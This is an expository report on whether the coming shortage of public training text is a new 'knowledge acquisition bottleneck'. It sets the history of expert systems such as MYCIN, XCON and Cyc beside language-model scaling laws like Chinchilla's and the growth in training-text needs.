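# Running Out of Training Text: Is It a New Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck?

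## How expert systems and language models get their knowledge

Expert systems and large language models are computer programs that answer questions people would otherwise ask a knowledgeable person. An expert system reaches conclusions by applying if-then rules that its builders took from human specialists. A language model learns patterns from a vast amount of text and answers by continuing the text a user gives it. Researchers began developing expert systems in the mid-1960s, and businesses adopted them widely in the 1980s. Language models have dominated artificial intelligence (AI) since the early 2020s.

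Expert systems and language models both depend on knowledge that people already hold. Builders of expert systems obtained it mostly by interviewing specialists, and the usual explanation of why the technology stalled is that conducting the interviews and turning them into rules took too long and cost too much. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum (1977) was already calling the acquisition of domain knowledge "the bottleneck problem". The phrase "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" now refers to the limit placed on these systems by how slow and expensive it is to elicit, encode and maintain expert knowledge. Developers of language models could avoid the interviews because people had already written down an enormous amount. That supply is also finite, and forecasters expect developers to use up the public stock some time between 2026 and 2032.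 Will a shortage of text stall language models, as the cost of interviews is said to have stalled expert systems?

### An expert system and one of its rules

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers wrote in the 1970s, advised physicians on bacterial infections and which drugs to treat them with. In *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, its builders define an expert system as an AI program that gives expert-level solutions to complex problems, that people can understand, and that takes in new knowledge easily. An expert system's two main parts are the knowledge base, which stores facts and associations about the subject, and the inference engine, which applies them to a particular case. The engine can be separated from the knowledge base and reused. To build PUFF, a program that diagnoses lung disorders, Feigenbaum's group took MYCIN, removed the rules about infections, and kept the engine.

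Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical MYCIN rule, number 36. Under this rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory staining test), is rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, which expresses strength of belief on a scale from -1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

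The engine works backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, MYCIN retrieves every rule for inferring identity, including rule 36, and checks the conditions. If the organism's shape is still unknown, finding it becomes a new goal, and the program tries any rules for inferring shape. If those fail, it prints a question for the physician, and if the physician has no answer either, it drops rule 36 and continues. If the conditions hold but are not fully certain, the program takes the lowest of their certainty factors and lowers the certainty of the conclusion accordingly.

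People had to supply rules like rule 36. Van Melle explains that a medical expert ordinarily stated a piece of knowledge in English and a programmer converted it into code. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, brought a working prototype to his meetings with two Stanford physicians so that they could see what followed from the rules they had stated. The rule base grew to about 500 rules in this way. The builders call the whole process of mapping an expert's knowledge into a program "knowledge engineering". Getting the knowledge out of the expert, by interview, observation or test, is the part called "knowledge elicitation".

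According to Feigenbaum, no medical textbook contained the 55 rules that the expert system PUFF had in 1977. Engineers worked them out with one lung physiologist by going through a hundred cases chosen to cover the range of disease. Feigenbaum thought that much of what experts know is private because they are unaware that they know it, though they would be willing to share it.

### A language model and one sentence of its text

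A physician might write in a case report, "The culture grew a gram-negative anaerobic rod, probably Bacteroides." This sentence contains much the same knowledge as rule 36, and a language model can learn from it without anyone restating it as a rule.

Software first splits the sentence into tokens. *Data Therapist* (2025), a paper on collecting knowledge from specialists, describes tokens as typically words or parts of words. In English, a token averages about 0.8 of a word. The model is a very large formula with typically billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given the tokens up to "probably", the formula produces a probability for every token that could come next. Training then compares these probabilities with the token the physician wrote.

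The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If an untrained model gives the first piece of "Bacteroides" a probability of 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. If a later version gives it 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, repeats this over a very large body of text. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP, and it grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. In post-training, developers then shape the pretrained model with worked examples, people's ratings of its answers, or rewards for success.

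MYCIN's certainty factor of 0.6 was a judgement about bacteria, whereas the model's probability of 0.5 in this illustration describes what writers tend to put after the word "probably". The model's number is accurate about the bacteria only to the extent that the writers were.

### Rules and samples

People who build expert systems collect explicit statements, each meant to hold for every case that satisfies its conditions. Language model developers instead collect samples of what people happened to write, and use training to find whatever regularities the samples contain.

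An expert states a rule once, a programmer encodes it once, and the system can use it from then on. Anyone who thinks the rule is wrong can find it and change it. Learning from samples of text is less efficient. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li which found that a model may need thousands of examples to learn one fact. It also cites the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot answer when the question starts from B. For both reasons, simply continuing to train a model on a small specialist collection works badly. An engineer also cannot delete what a trained model has learned about *Bacteroides* the way one would delete rule 36, because that knowledge is spread across the model's parameters.

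The great advantage of samples is that experts don't have to explain their reasoning. A physician's case report reflects the physician's judgement even if the physician could not have justified it to an interviewer. Tom Gruber, who worked on the bottleneck as a doctoral student in the 1980s, wrote a program that interviewed a heart surgeon about a case and asked for the reasons behind each decision. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on his website, contrasts this with present-day models, which learn from examples of people solving problems that come without justifications. The page blames the bottleneck for the failure of expert systems to spread, but adds that relational databases, the rival technology, were easier to build and maintain.

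Most explicit human knowledge is recorded in ordinary written language, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, but until recently no computer could extract and formalize it on a large scale. Knowledge engineers interviewed specialists one at a time, even though libraries were full of written knowledge.

*The Curious Language Model* (2025) classifies knowledge by where a model would have to get it. Two of its categories are not found in any documents, so training on more text of the usual sort would not supply them. Institutional knowledge is held by experts who have never written it down, and the only way to get it is to ask them. Experimental knowledge is not known even to experts, so someone has to run an experiment to get it.

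### Earlier comparisons

Several writers have compared expert systems with language models, or with machine learning more broadly, and reached quite different conclusions. In Mind Matters' *What Chatbots Have Achieved, and What They Haven't — and Can't*, a former builder of expert systems for diagnosing software faults says that chatbots succeeded where his own systems failed, which implies that the old bottleneck is gone. He denies that this success makes chatbots creative.

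Walid Saba, in *Did We Just Replace the 'Knowledge Bottleneck' With a 'Data Bottleneck'?*, suspects that the knowledge bottleneck only moved. His title resembles this report's question, but his complaint is about labour. He writes that data scientists spend more than half their time, and by some estimates almost 80 per cent of it, preparing and cleaning data, so that no longer writing rules by hand brought no net gain. This is a shortage of clean data rather than of data itself, and more staff or better software can relieve it.

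*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post on ICLR Blogposts, a site attached to a machine-learning conference, responds to the "bitter lesson" of Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton held that methods relying on computation beat methods into which researchers build their own knowledge. The post argues that this leaves a loophole for human knowledge that arrives through the training data. A program learning chess or Go can generate as many games as it needs, but somebody has to write a text before a model can train on it. Scaling up language models therefore deepened their dependence on human knowledge. The post even likens selecting training data to suit chosen tests to the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand. The dependence is hard to dispute, but this comparison is loose, because people choosing documents need not be able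 to state the patterns in them, which was the hard part of writing patterns by hand.

The most direct comparison with expert systems concerns post-training. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on the money paid to physicians, people with doctorates and other experts to write questions with worked answers. Millidge calls this "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era", except that experts now supply many examples of their thinking for the model to imitate instead of having it programmed as code. He takes the need for such effort as a sign that current models lack some core ability to learn, and he has slightly lengthened his estimate of how long human-level AI will take. Patel adds that a supply chain of companies now builds environments where models practice skills such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet,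 which would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job. The observation about spending is sound, but the inference from it is weaker, because a company might buy expert examples as the quickest way to a better product this year, even if slower ways exist.

*BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) tests interviewing as a way to get training material from specialists. Knowledge engineers in the 1980s developed structured interviews and think-aloud sessions to write if-then rules, whereas post-training needs chains of reasoning in ordinary language. In both cases, specialists leave out steps that seem obvious to them. In the experiment, a specialist in narrative fiction produced 20 explanations alone and 20 in conversation with an interviewer, and three language models graded all 40 on five qualities. The conversations averaged 4.80 for naturalness of reasoning, against 1.30 for the solo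 texts. The solo texts contained more information per passage, and the conversations' lead in completeness was not statistically significant. The evidence for the method is weak because Zou and Xu were themselves the specialist and the interviewer, and no human graded the results, but the paper does show that elicitation has returned as a research problem in language-model training.

In an interview quoted in the ICLR Blogposts article, Sutton describes language models as both a massive use of computation and a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He asks whether they will "reach the limits of the data" and give way to systems that learn from experience, but leaves the question open.

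### Three questions

The comparison becomes testable once it turns into questions that evidence can answer for both technologies:

1. Does each further unit of knowledge cost more than the last?
2. Can another source replace the scarce one?
3. Can the system produce new knowledge that something outside it checks?

A rising cost alone would not stall language models, because developers could turn to a different source or have the models generate what they need. The strong form of the comparison with expert systems holds only if the cost rises and each alternative is either unavailable or too expensive to help.

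The effort of acquiring knowledge is easiest to measure for expert systems, where it can be counted per rule. Feigenbaum reports that PUFF's 55 rules took less than 50 hours of the physiologist's time, or under an hour per rule, plus some weeks of engineering. That is little time, but the effort needed for later rules matters more, once the obvious ones are in and each addition has to fit with all the others. Language models have no such natural unit, so researchers measure how much additional text it takes to lower the prediction error, or raise a test score, by a given amount. There is reason to expect this requirement to grow as well, because almost any large sample of language covers the common patterns, while the rare ones form a long tail that further sampling reaches slowly. If a model needs thousands of examples to learn a fact, it will need far more text to learn the facts that few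 people write about.

Proposed substitutes for new text include repeating the same text, video, model-written text and paid specialists. The ICLR Blogposts author rejects model-written text because the model producing it relies on the same human knowledge. More promisingly, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can infer experts' unspoken decision steps from examples of their behaviour and explain them to novices. If this proves reliable, records of people at work could replace some interviews with experts, though the knowledge would still come from people.

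Generating new knowledge and checking it against an outside source is the only way around the bottleneck that does not depend on people to supply the knowledge, and early work on expert systems included an example. Feigenbaum's group needed rules for how molecules break apart in a mass spectrometer, an instrument that fragments a chemical sample and measures the pieces. They wrote a program, META-DENDRAL, that took spectra recorded from known molecules and proposed rules, starting with the most general. It discarded the rules that the spectra did not support, so the check did not depend on an expert's ability to explain what he knew. The program recreated rules that the group had earlier obtained from chemists. It also found rules for compounds whose behaviour chemists had not fully worked out, and a chemistry journal published them.

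The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), names reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the major new stage of language model training in 2025. A model attempts problems, largely in mathematics and programming, a program marks the answers automatically, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Zou and Xu say that the fiction they worked on has no single right answer for such a program to mark against.

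## How the cost of eliciting rules held back expert systems, 1970s to 1990s

In 1977 Feigenbaum listed acquiring knowledge as one of several technical problems in building an expert system, along with representing the knowledge and using it to reason. By the early 1980s he ranked it above the others, calling it "the critical bottleneck problem" of AI in *Knowledge Engineering: The Applied Side of Artificial Intelligence*. Computer scientists were working with one expert at a time to draw out rules of thumb, and he expected the field to need automatic methods instead.

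The phrase "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" spread so widely that Nicholson (1992), in *Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems*, called it a cliché. He traced the bottleneck to three features of a typical project: engineers could not encode knowledge before they had it, a useful system needed a lot of knowledge, and each piece took a long time to collect. Slow interviews therefore delayed everything that followed.

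### From an interview to a working rule

Rule 36, the MYCIN rule for recognizing *Bacteroides*, illustrates the work of eliciting a rule. Suppose a physician tells a knowledge engineer that a gram-negative rod that grows without oxygen is usually *Bacteroides*. Before writing the rule, the engineer has to find out whether "grows without oxygen" is a laboratory result or something the physician infers from where the infection is, and whether the program already has a name for that property. The engineer also has to ask how strong the evidence is, and the physician, who has probably never put a number on it, offers 0.6.

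Next, the engineer runs the draft rule on old cases with known answers. In one of them the organism is *Fusobacterium*, another gram-negative rod that grows without oxygen, but the program ranks *Bacteroides* first. The physician sees the mistake immediately. When the engineer asks how he can tell, he says the rods had pointed ends. He left this out of the first interview because nobody had shown him a case in which it mattered. The engineer adds a question about the ends of the rods and a second rule that uses the answer.

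The new rule then has to work alongside the older ones. When two MYCIN rules supported the same conclusion with certainty factors x and y, the program combined them as x + y(1 − x). Suppose the physician later adds a rule that such a rod, if it comes from an abdominal infection, is *Bacteroides* with certainty 0.6. For a patient who satisfies both rules, the certainty rises to 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.84. That is reasonable if the site of the infection is separate evidence. If the second rule mostly restates the first, the program has counted the same evidence twice, although each rule looks right when read alone. The engineer can catch this only by rerunning earlier cases, and lowering one of the certainty factors to fix it may cause an error in a case the program used to get right.

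### What experts could not say

The physician in this example could explain his reasoning once he saw a failure, but often experts could not do even that. Nicholson describes a theory from cognitive psychology about why. A beginner works from facts he can state. Practice turns these into fast responses to familiar situations, called "compiled productions", which the expert can no longer inspect. An interviewer who asks for the reasoning gets the facts the expert can still recall, which may differ from what he relies on. Companies that pay experts to write worked answers for language models now face the same difficulty.

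Nicholson thought the problem could be overcome. He argued that the facts experts can state are generally enough to build an accurate knowledge base if the software that collects them can also turn them into rules, much as a novice does when learning a skill.

Researchers designed interviews around this difficulty. In the repertory grid, a technique borrowed from psychology, the expert looks at three items at a time, such as three diseases, and says how two of them are alike and differ from the third. The expert then rates all the items on that distinction and does not have to state a general rule. Nicholson compared the grid with a simpler method in which people describe a small set of examples. Volunteers used his software to record their own knowledge of a subject by both methods. The methods produced equally accurate knowledge bases, but the grid took more effort.

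One survey counted 65 computer tools for acquiring knowledge by 1989, and Nicholson found little evidence to guide anyone choosing among them.

### The effort behind MYCIN, XCON and Cyc

Digital Equipment Corporation sold its VAX computers as collections of parts that had to fit together. Its expert system for checking orders began as a research program called R1 and was later renamed XCON. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) explains that the program took a customer's order, worked out what had to change for the computer to function, and drew diagrams of how the components connected. It contained enough knowledge about the parts to determine the next step at each stage, so it hardly needed to search through alternatives. Digital's factories used it regularly from January 1980. By 1986, according to Middlesex University's lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders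 with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year.

XCON had somewhat under 800 rules when Digital began to use it, and roughly 3,300 by the end of 1983. Soloway (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reports 6,200 rules after seven years, with about half of them changing every year. That is around twelve rules every working day. The rules changed because Digital's products changed, and a new disk drive or cabinet could make old advice wrong. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but Soloway reports that it was becoming harder and harder to change.

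Estimates of the labour involved are less reliable. The comparison below circulated around 1990 among researchers who favoured learning rules from examples, including Donald Michie, whose company sold software that did this.

| System | Task | How its builders got the rules | Rules | Person-years to build | Person-years to maintain, each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Advice on infections | Interviews | 400 | 100 | not given |
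| XCON | Configuring computers | Interviews | 8,000 | 180 | 30 |
| GASOIL | Designing oil and gas separators | Learned from examples | 2,800 | 1 | 0.1 |
| BMT | Configuring fire protection equipment | Learned from examples | 30,000 | 9 | 2 |

By these figures, XCON's builders produced about 44 rules per person-year, while BMT's produced more than 3,000. The gap is too large to dismiss, but it overstates the advantage of learning rules automatically, because a learning program can turn every path through a decision tree into a "rule", including trivial ones, whereas an engineer writes a rule because a case requires it. The MYCIN figure also seems to include years of research into how to build such a program, and other estimates are nearer 20 person-years.

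XCON was worth the cost. Even at a generous $200,000 per person-year, 30 person-years come to $6 million, about a quarter of the estimated savings. Elicitation is largely a cost per system, not per use, so a company that processed thousands of orders a year could afford far more of it than one with a few dozen difficult decisions.

Cyc was the most ambitious attempt to encode knowledge by hand. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, to write down the common sense that expert systems lacked, such as the fact that people stop buying things after they die. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. In 1995 he reported that about 100 person-years had gone into Cyc and that his staff had entered roughly a million statements about 100,000 concepts.

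This works out at 10,000 statements per person-year, or about five an hour, so adding each piece of common sense had not become slow. But the job was still unfinished after four times the planned number of statements. Lenat had also expected the work to get easier. Once Cyc contained enough knowledge, staff would describe new things by copying and editing similar entries, and within about ten years the program would learn mainly by reading. But in 1995 people were still typing in most of its basic knowledge.

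### Tools for questioning experts

In the mid-1970s Randall Davis, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote TEIRESIAS, a program that let physicians correct MYCIN without a programmer. When MYCIN got a case wrong, the physician asked how it had reached its answer. TEIRESIAS displayed in English the rules MYCIN had used, then the rules behind those, until the physician found a faulty rule or realized that one was missing. The physician then typed a correction in simple English, and TEIRESIAS translated it into code.

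TEIRESIAS also compared the correction with a "rule model", a summary of the conditions that existing rules on the same subject tended to share. For example, most rules that used the site of a culture and the type of infection to classify an organism also included a condition about how the organism had entered the body. If the new rule left this out, the program flagged the omission and offered to write the missing condition. It then reran the case to check the result.

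Rule models are useful only when there are already plenty of rules to summarize. TEIRESIAS could help a physician repair a mature knowledge base, but engineers starting on a new subject still had to decide for themselves which concepts the program needed. The interviewing program that Tom Gruber wrote in the 1980s had a similar limit. According to his website, it was meant to learn strategy from a heart surgeon, such as which order of tests and treatments keeps the risk lowest. It needed a good deal of diagnostic knowledge before it could present him with a case to work on. The website describes learning this kind of strategy directly from experts as a still-unsolved problem.

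Under KADS, a European research programme that began in the mid-1980s, engineers built a model of the task before writing any rules. The model kept facts about the subject separate from the steps of reasoning and from the order of those steps. KADS researchers, many of them at the University of Amsterdam, rejected the idea that experts have ready-made rules in their heads for engineers to extract. The programme supplied a library of outline models for common tasks. The outline for diagnosis might start with a complaint, propose possible causes, select a test, and compare the result with what each cause would predict. An engineer using it knew to ask which complaints occur, what causes them and which tests tell the causes apart.

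The outlines could be reused, unlike MYCIN's rules about bacteria, and the written model helped whoever had to change the system later. KADS made interviews more orderly, but an expert still had to supply every complaint, cause and test.

### Learning rules from recorded cases

Feigenbaum's group already had a program, META-DENDRAL, that avoided most of the interviews by using recorded spectra to learn how molecules break apart. It first listed the bond breakages that could explain each peak in a known molecule's spectrum. It then searched for rules, starting with something as broad as "a bond between any two atoms breaks" and adding one detail at a time about the neighbouring atoms, as long as each addition improved the explanation of the data. Finally, it merged overlapping rules and narrowed any that predicted peaks missing from the spectra.

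To find new rules, the program still needed chemists to give it the vocabulary of atoms and bonds and assumptions about which breakages were possible. It also needed an instrument that had recorded the right answers, and few occupations had anything comparable.

Ross Quinlan, an Australian computer scientist, developed a more general method called ID3 in the late 1970s. He thought interviews yielded only a few rules per person per day, too few for systems that might need thousands. ID3 takes cases with known outcomes and builds a decision tree, a sequence of questions that ends in an answer. It chooses each question by how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the outcome. If a fraction p of the cases have one outcome and the rest have the other, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

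H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

If four of eight broken machines have a faulty fan and the other four have a faulty power supply, the entropy is 1 bit. The question "Is it hot?" might divide them into two groups of four, one with three fan faults and one power fault, the other with one fan fault and three power faults. Each group has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the question reduces the entropy by 0.19 bits. If "Does it switch on?" separates the two faults perfectly, it reduces the entropy by the full bit, and ID3 puts that question at the top of the tree. For large collections, ID3 built a tree from a sample, tested it on the remaining cases, added some of the misclassified cases to the sample, and built a new tree.

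Quinlan's early tests were on chess endgames, where a computer could work out the right answer for any position. ID3 produced accurate trees, but inventing the features that described each position took Quinlan far longer than running the program. Chess experts also found the trees hard to follow. Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie, tackled this by having an expert divide the problem into small parts and learning a separate tree for each. GASOIL shows that companies could use such methods profitably when examples were available, but ID3 could not learn decisions that nobody had recorded.

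Lenat's earlier program AM, finished in 1976, needed no recorded cases. It began with 115 basic concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 rules of thumb for modifying concepts, looking for examples and judging what was interesting. At each step it picked the most promising task from a ranked list. AM arrived at the natural numbers, multiplication and prime numbers. It also proposed Goldbach's eighteenth-century conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

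AM then stopped producing good ideas. Its rules of thumb suited sets better than the number theory it had reached, and it could not invent better rules. Lenat and John Seely Brown later argued that much of its success came from Lisp, the programming language in which it represented concepts. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small random change to a definition often produces another meaningful one. AM also did not prove anything, so its own rules and Lenat's guidance determined which ideas counted as interesting.

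### Corrections that left other rules alone

Paul Compton and his colleagues in Sydney developed ripple-down rules out of frustration with maintaining an expert system that commented on thyroid tests. The system's rules had grown longer and more tangled with each exception. The group concluded that experts seldom describe how they reached a judgement. Instead, they justify it, and the justification depends on which alternative they are arguing against.

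They therefore designed a system in which an expert only has to justify corrections. Each rule is stored with the case that prompted it. When the system gives a wrong comment on a new case, the expert supplies the right one, and the software shows how the new case differs from the stored one. The expert picks the differences that matter, which become the conditions of a new rule. The software attaches this rule as an exception to the rule that failed. The program consults the exception only when the older rule would have fired, so the correction cannot disturb the rest of the knowledge base.

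In the early 1990s, a pathologist at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney used this method to build a system of about 2,000 rules, four times the size of MYCIN, without a knowledge engineer. Each rule typically took a few minutes. The method sometimes required entering the same knowledge in several branches. It suited laboratory tests particularly well because the data arrived in digital form with a fixed list of measurements, whereas tasks that depend on a conversation or a physical examination have no such list.

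Researchers in the 1980s could avoid the bottleneck, at least for classifying cases that somebody had already recorded in a regular form. But none of their methods gave a program broad knowledge of a subject without a great deal of human preparation.

### Why the boom ended

Expert systems declined after the optimism of the mid-1980s, but whether the bottleneck caused this is a separate question. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, recalls that the main AI conference of 1985 drew over 7,500 people and felt like a rock concert. A forecast from that year had expert-system revenue growing about elevenfold by 1990. By 2000, Gaines writes, the forecasts did not seem to have come true. A public list of expert-system products still had over 60 entries, but most of the companies behind them had disappeared.

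In the forecast's estimate for 1985, specialized AI computers made up half of the market and expert systems only a tenth. Many of these computers were Lisp machines, workstations designed to run the language in which American researchers wrote most of their AI programs. From about 1987, ordinary workstations could run Lisp well enough at a much lower price, and sales of Lisp machines collapsed. Cheaper hardware can explain why the crash came when it did. Slow elicitation cannot, because it had been just as slow in 1983, when the industry was booming. But cheaper hardware should also have made expert systems cheaper to run, so it does not explain why they failed to spread afterwards.

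Inflated expectations made the disappointment worse. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, blamed some of these expectations on flamboyant terms such as "artificial intelligence", and compared the claims with case studies of actual projects.

Companies also had to connect expert systems to the software they already ran. Gruber mainly blames the bottleneck for their decline, but his point about relational databases suggests a simpler explanation, that businesses could do much of what they wanted without an expert system. By 1992, Nicholson saw developers increasingly embedding expert systems in conventional software, where they got information from a database or another program instead of a person. Gaines describes a company that first sold a tool for building expert systems and later supplied the "business rules" layer of ordinary corporate software. He calls this the Michie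 effect, after Donald Michie's observation that people stop regarding a technique as AI once they understand it. If he is right, expert systems seemed to decline partly because people stopped calling them that.

Some systems stayed in use and were still called expert systems. Gaines cites one at the drug company Eli Lilly that monitored fermentation tanks and saved 40 hours a month for a specialist named Phil. Staff called it "Phil in a box", and it took over that part of his job before he retired in 1993. The chapter *Eliciting Expertise* also extends elicitation methods to intranets and best-practice guidelines, and some of the results are never put into a computer.

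Critics also complained that expert systems were brittle, working well within their subject but failing absurdly just outside it. Lenat's example was a medical program that might diagnose a rusty old car with measles. He considered brittleness and the acquisition bottleneck closely connected, since people must spell out everything for a program without common sense, and he began Cyc to overcome both. Maintenance was just as closely tied to the bottleneck, because changing half of XCON's rules every year meant finding out each time what somebody at Digital knew about the new parts.

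The strongest doubts about the bottleneck came from commercial practice. In 1988 J. Cullen and A. Bryman published "The Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck: Time for Reassessment?" in the journal *Expert Systems*. They had good reason to ask, because companies were building expert systems at an increasing rate, often with no method beyond an engineer's intuition. The chemical company DuPont alone expected to have over 2,000 by 1991. Researchers had spent years developing elicitation methods without knowing whether industry used them.

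A small system could be worth building if a few days with one expert were enough. DuPont planned 2,000 such systems, but it avoided the bottleneck by keeping each one small, so its plans do not show that large systems had become easy to build. Better evidence is scarce because businesses kept their projects secret. In *Expert systems in UK business*, D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins therefore had to give up on statistics and report their impressions of organizations they had picked as likely to have interesting experience.

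The bottleneck limited how large and how broad an expert system could become, and so kept the technology from becoming what its promoters had promised. On this evidence, though, the bottleneck did not end the boom.

### Costs that grew with the knowledge base

Replacing outdated rules takes more work as a system grows, even if each rule takes no longer to write than the first. Suppose a team can write or rewrite K rules a year, and a fraction f of the system's N rules goes out of date each year. Repairs use fN of that capacity, leaving K − fN for new rules. Growth stops when N reaches K/f. With half its rules changing every year, XCON could stay at 6,200 rules only if its team could rewrite 3,100 a year. To double the system, Digital would have needed to double that capacity permanently. The same team could maintain a much larger system about bacteria or lung disease, because those subjects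 change more slowly than a computer catalogue.

The work of checking rules against one another can grow faster still. PUFF's 55 rules form 1,485 possible pairs, MYCIN's 500 form about 125,000, and XCON's 6,200 form about 19 million. Most pairs don't interact, but an engineer who changes a rule has to know which other rules interact with it. This would slow each edit and reduce K as the system grew, which fits Soloway's report that XCON was becoming harder to change.

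Digital responded with a new rule language, RIME, in which programmers grouped rules by the part of the problem they solved and made the order of the steps explicit. If 6,200 rules interact only within groups of 50, the number of pairs that can interact drops from 19 million to about 152,000. Cyc's staff similarly divided its statements into "microtheories", each of which only had to be internally consistent. Ripple-down rules limited interactions the most, and Compton's group found that adding a rule took about as long in a large system as in a small one.

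The effort of checking therefore depended heavily on how engineers organized the knowledge, and better designs could limit it. But even with a good design, somebody had to notice when a part, a drug or a price changed and find a person who knew what to do about it.

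## Why language models came to need more text than people have written, 2020 to 2024

Developers of language models could cheaply copy text that people had already written for their own purposes, so they needed no interviews. According to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), the best collections of the time took about half of their text from web pages and online discussions, 15 to 20 per cent from books and 10 to 20 per cent from scientific papers. Most of the rest was news and computer code.

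OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 240 billion words. Over the next two years, other developers built models up to three times as large and trained them on roughly the same amount of text. Developers were short of compute at the time, while text seemed plentiful.

### How error falls with size and text

These developers were following a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Kaplan and colleagues, who had published one in 2020, advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) checked this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

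They traced part of the earlier result to how Kaplan's group had scheduled training. Training programs adjust a model's parameters in large steps at first and smaller steps later, and the model turns out best if the steps reach their smallest size just as the text ends. Kaplan's group had planned the steps for one fixed amount of text, so when they measured a model's error partway through, the steps were still too large, and short training runs looked less effective than they could be. Training with little compute therefore seemed to require more text than it did, and the need for text seemed to grow only slowly as compute increased.

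The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their own results is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

L is the average penalty per token, the negative logarithm described earlier. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. No model can remove the 1.69, because even a perfect one could not be certain which word a writer will choose next. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows.

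DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. For Gopher, the formula gives a size term of about 0.05 and a text term of about 0.25, so too little text added five times as much to the predicted error as too few parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a new model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is higher, at 0.08, but its text term is only 0.16, so the predicted error drops from 1.99 to 1.94.

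That seemingly small improvement made a clear difference in use. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent correctly and Gopher 60.0 per cent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. Hoffmann and colleagues could afford only this one full-scale comparison, and they warned that Chinchilla's larger training set might have included some test material, particularly for tests of word prediction.

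The formula also helps answer whether each further unit of knowledge takes more text to acquire than the last. Halving the text term takes about twelve times as much text, whatever the starting point. Going from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens to 15 trillion lowers the predicted error by 0.08, while going from 15 trillion to 300 trillion lowers it by 0.05. Each further improvement therefore takes more text, as the long tail of rare patterns in language would suggest.

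### About twenty tokens for each parameter

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Total compute C is therefore roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed compute budget, a developer has to choose between a larger model and more text.

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to find the best balance between model size and amount of training text. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest error at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each to find the size with the lowest error. Third, they calculated the balance from the fitted formula. With all three methods, they found that model size and text should grow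 at about the same rate. The usual rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this with the one or two tokens per parameter used to train GPT-3 and Gopher.

If D = 20N, then C = 6 × (D/20) × D, which rearranges to

D = √(20C/6).

The best amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, so a developer with a hundred times the compute needs ten times the text.

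The correction to Kaplan's advice greatly increased the amount of text needed at large budgets. For a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 160,000 times the compute behind GPT-3, Kaplan's advice would call for about 6 trillion tokens, scaling up from GPT-3's 300 billion. The newer rule gives √(20 × 5 × 10²⁸ / 6), or about 400 trillion. Forecasts based on the older advice would not have shown a shortage.

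The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is approximate. For a model with a trillion parameters, the three methods give 21, 27 and 94 trillion tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the data and disputed Hoffmann and colleagues' confidence intervals for their fitted formula. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed a slight curve in their results, which suggests that the best models at very large computing budgets may be even smaller and need even more text.

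### Why developers went past the rule

The rule gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of training compute, but developers also pay to run the trained model. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. In early 2024 OpenAI's systems were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day. A model with 70 billion parameters generating text at that rate for a year would use about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eleven times what it took to train Chinchilla. A developer who expects heavy use can save money by training a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends, which researchers call overtraining.

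The figures below come from Hoffmann and colleagues and Villalobos and colleagues, with the ratios calculated from them.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 2022 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
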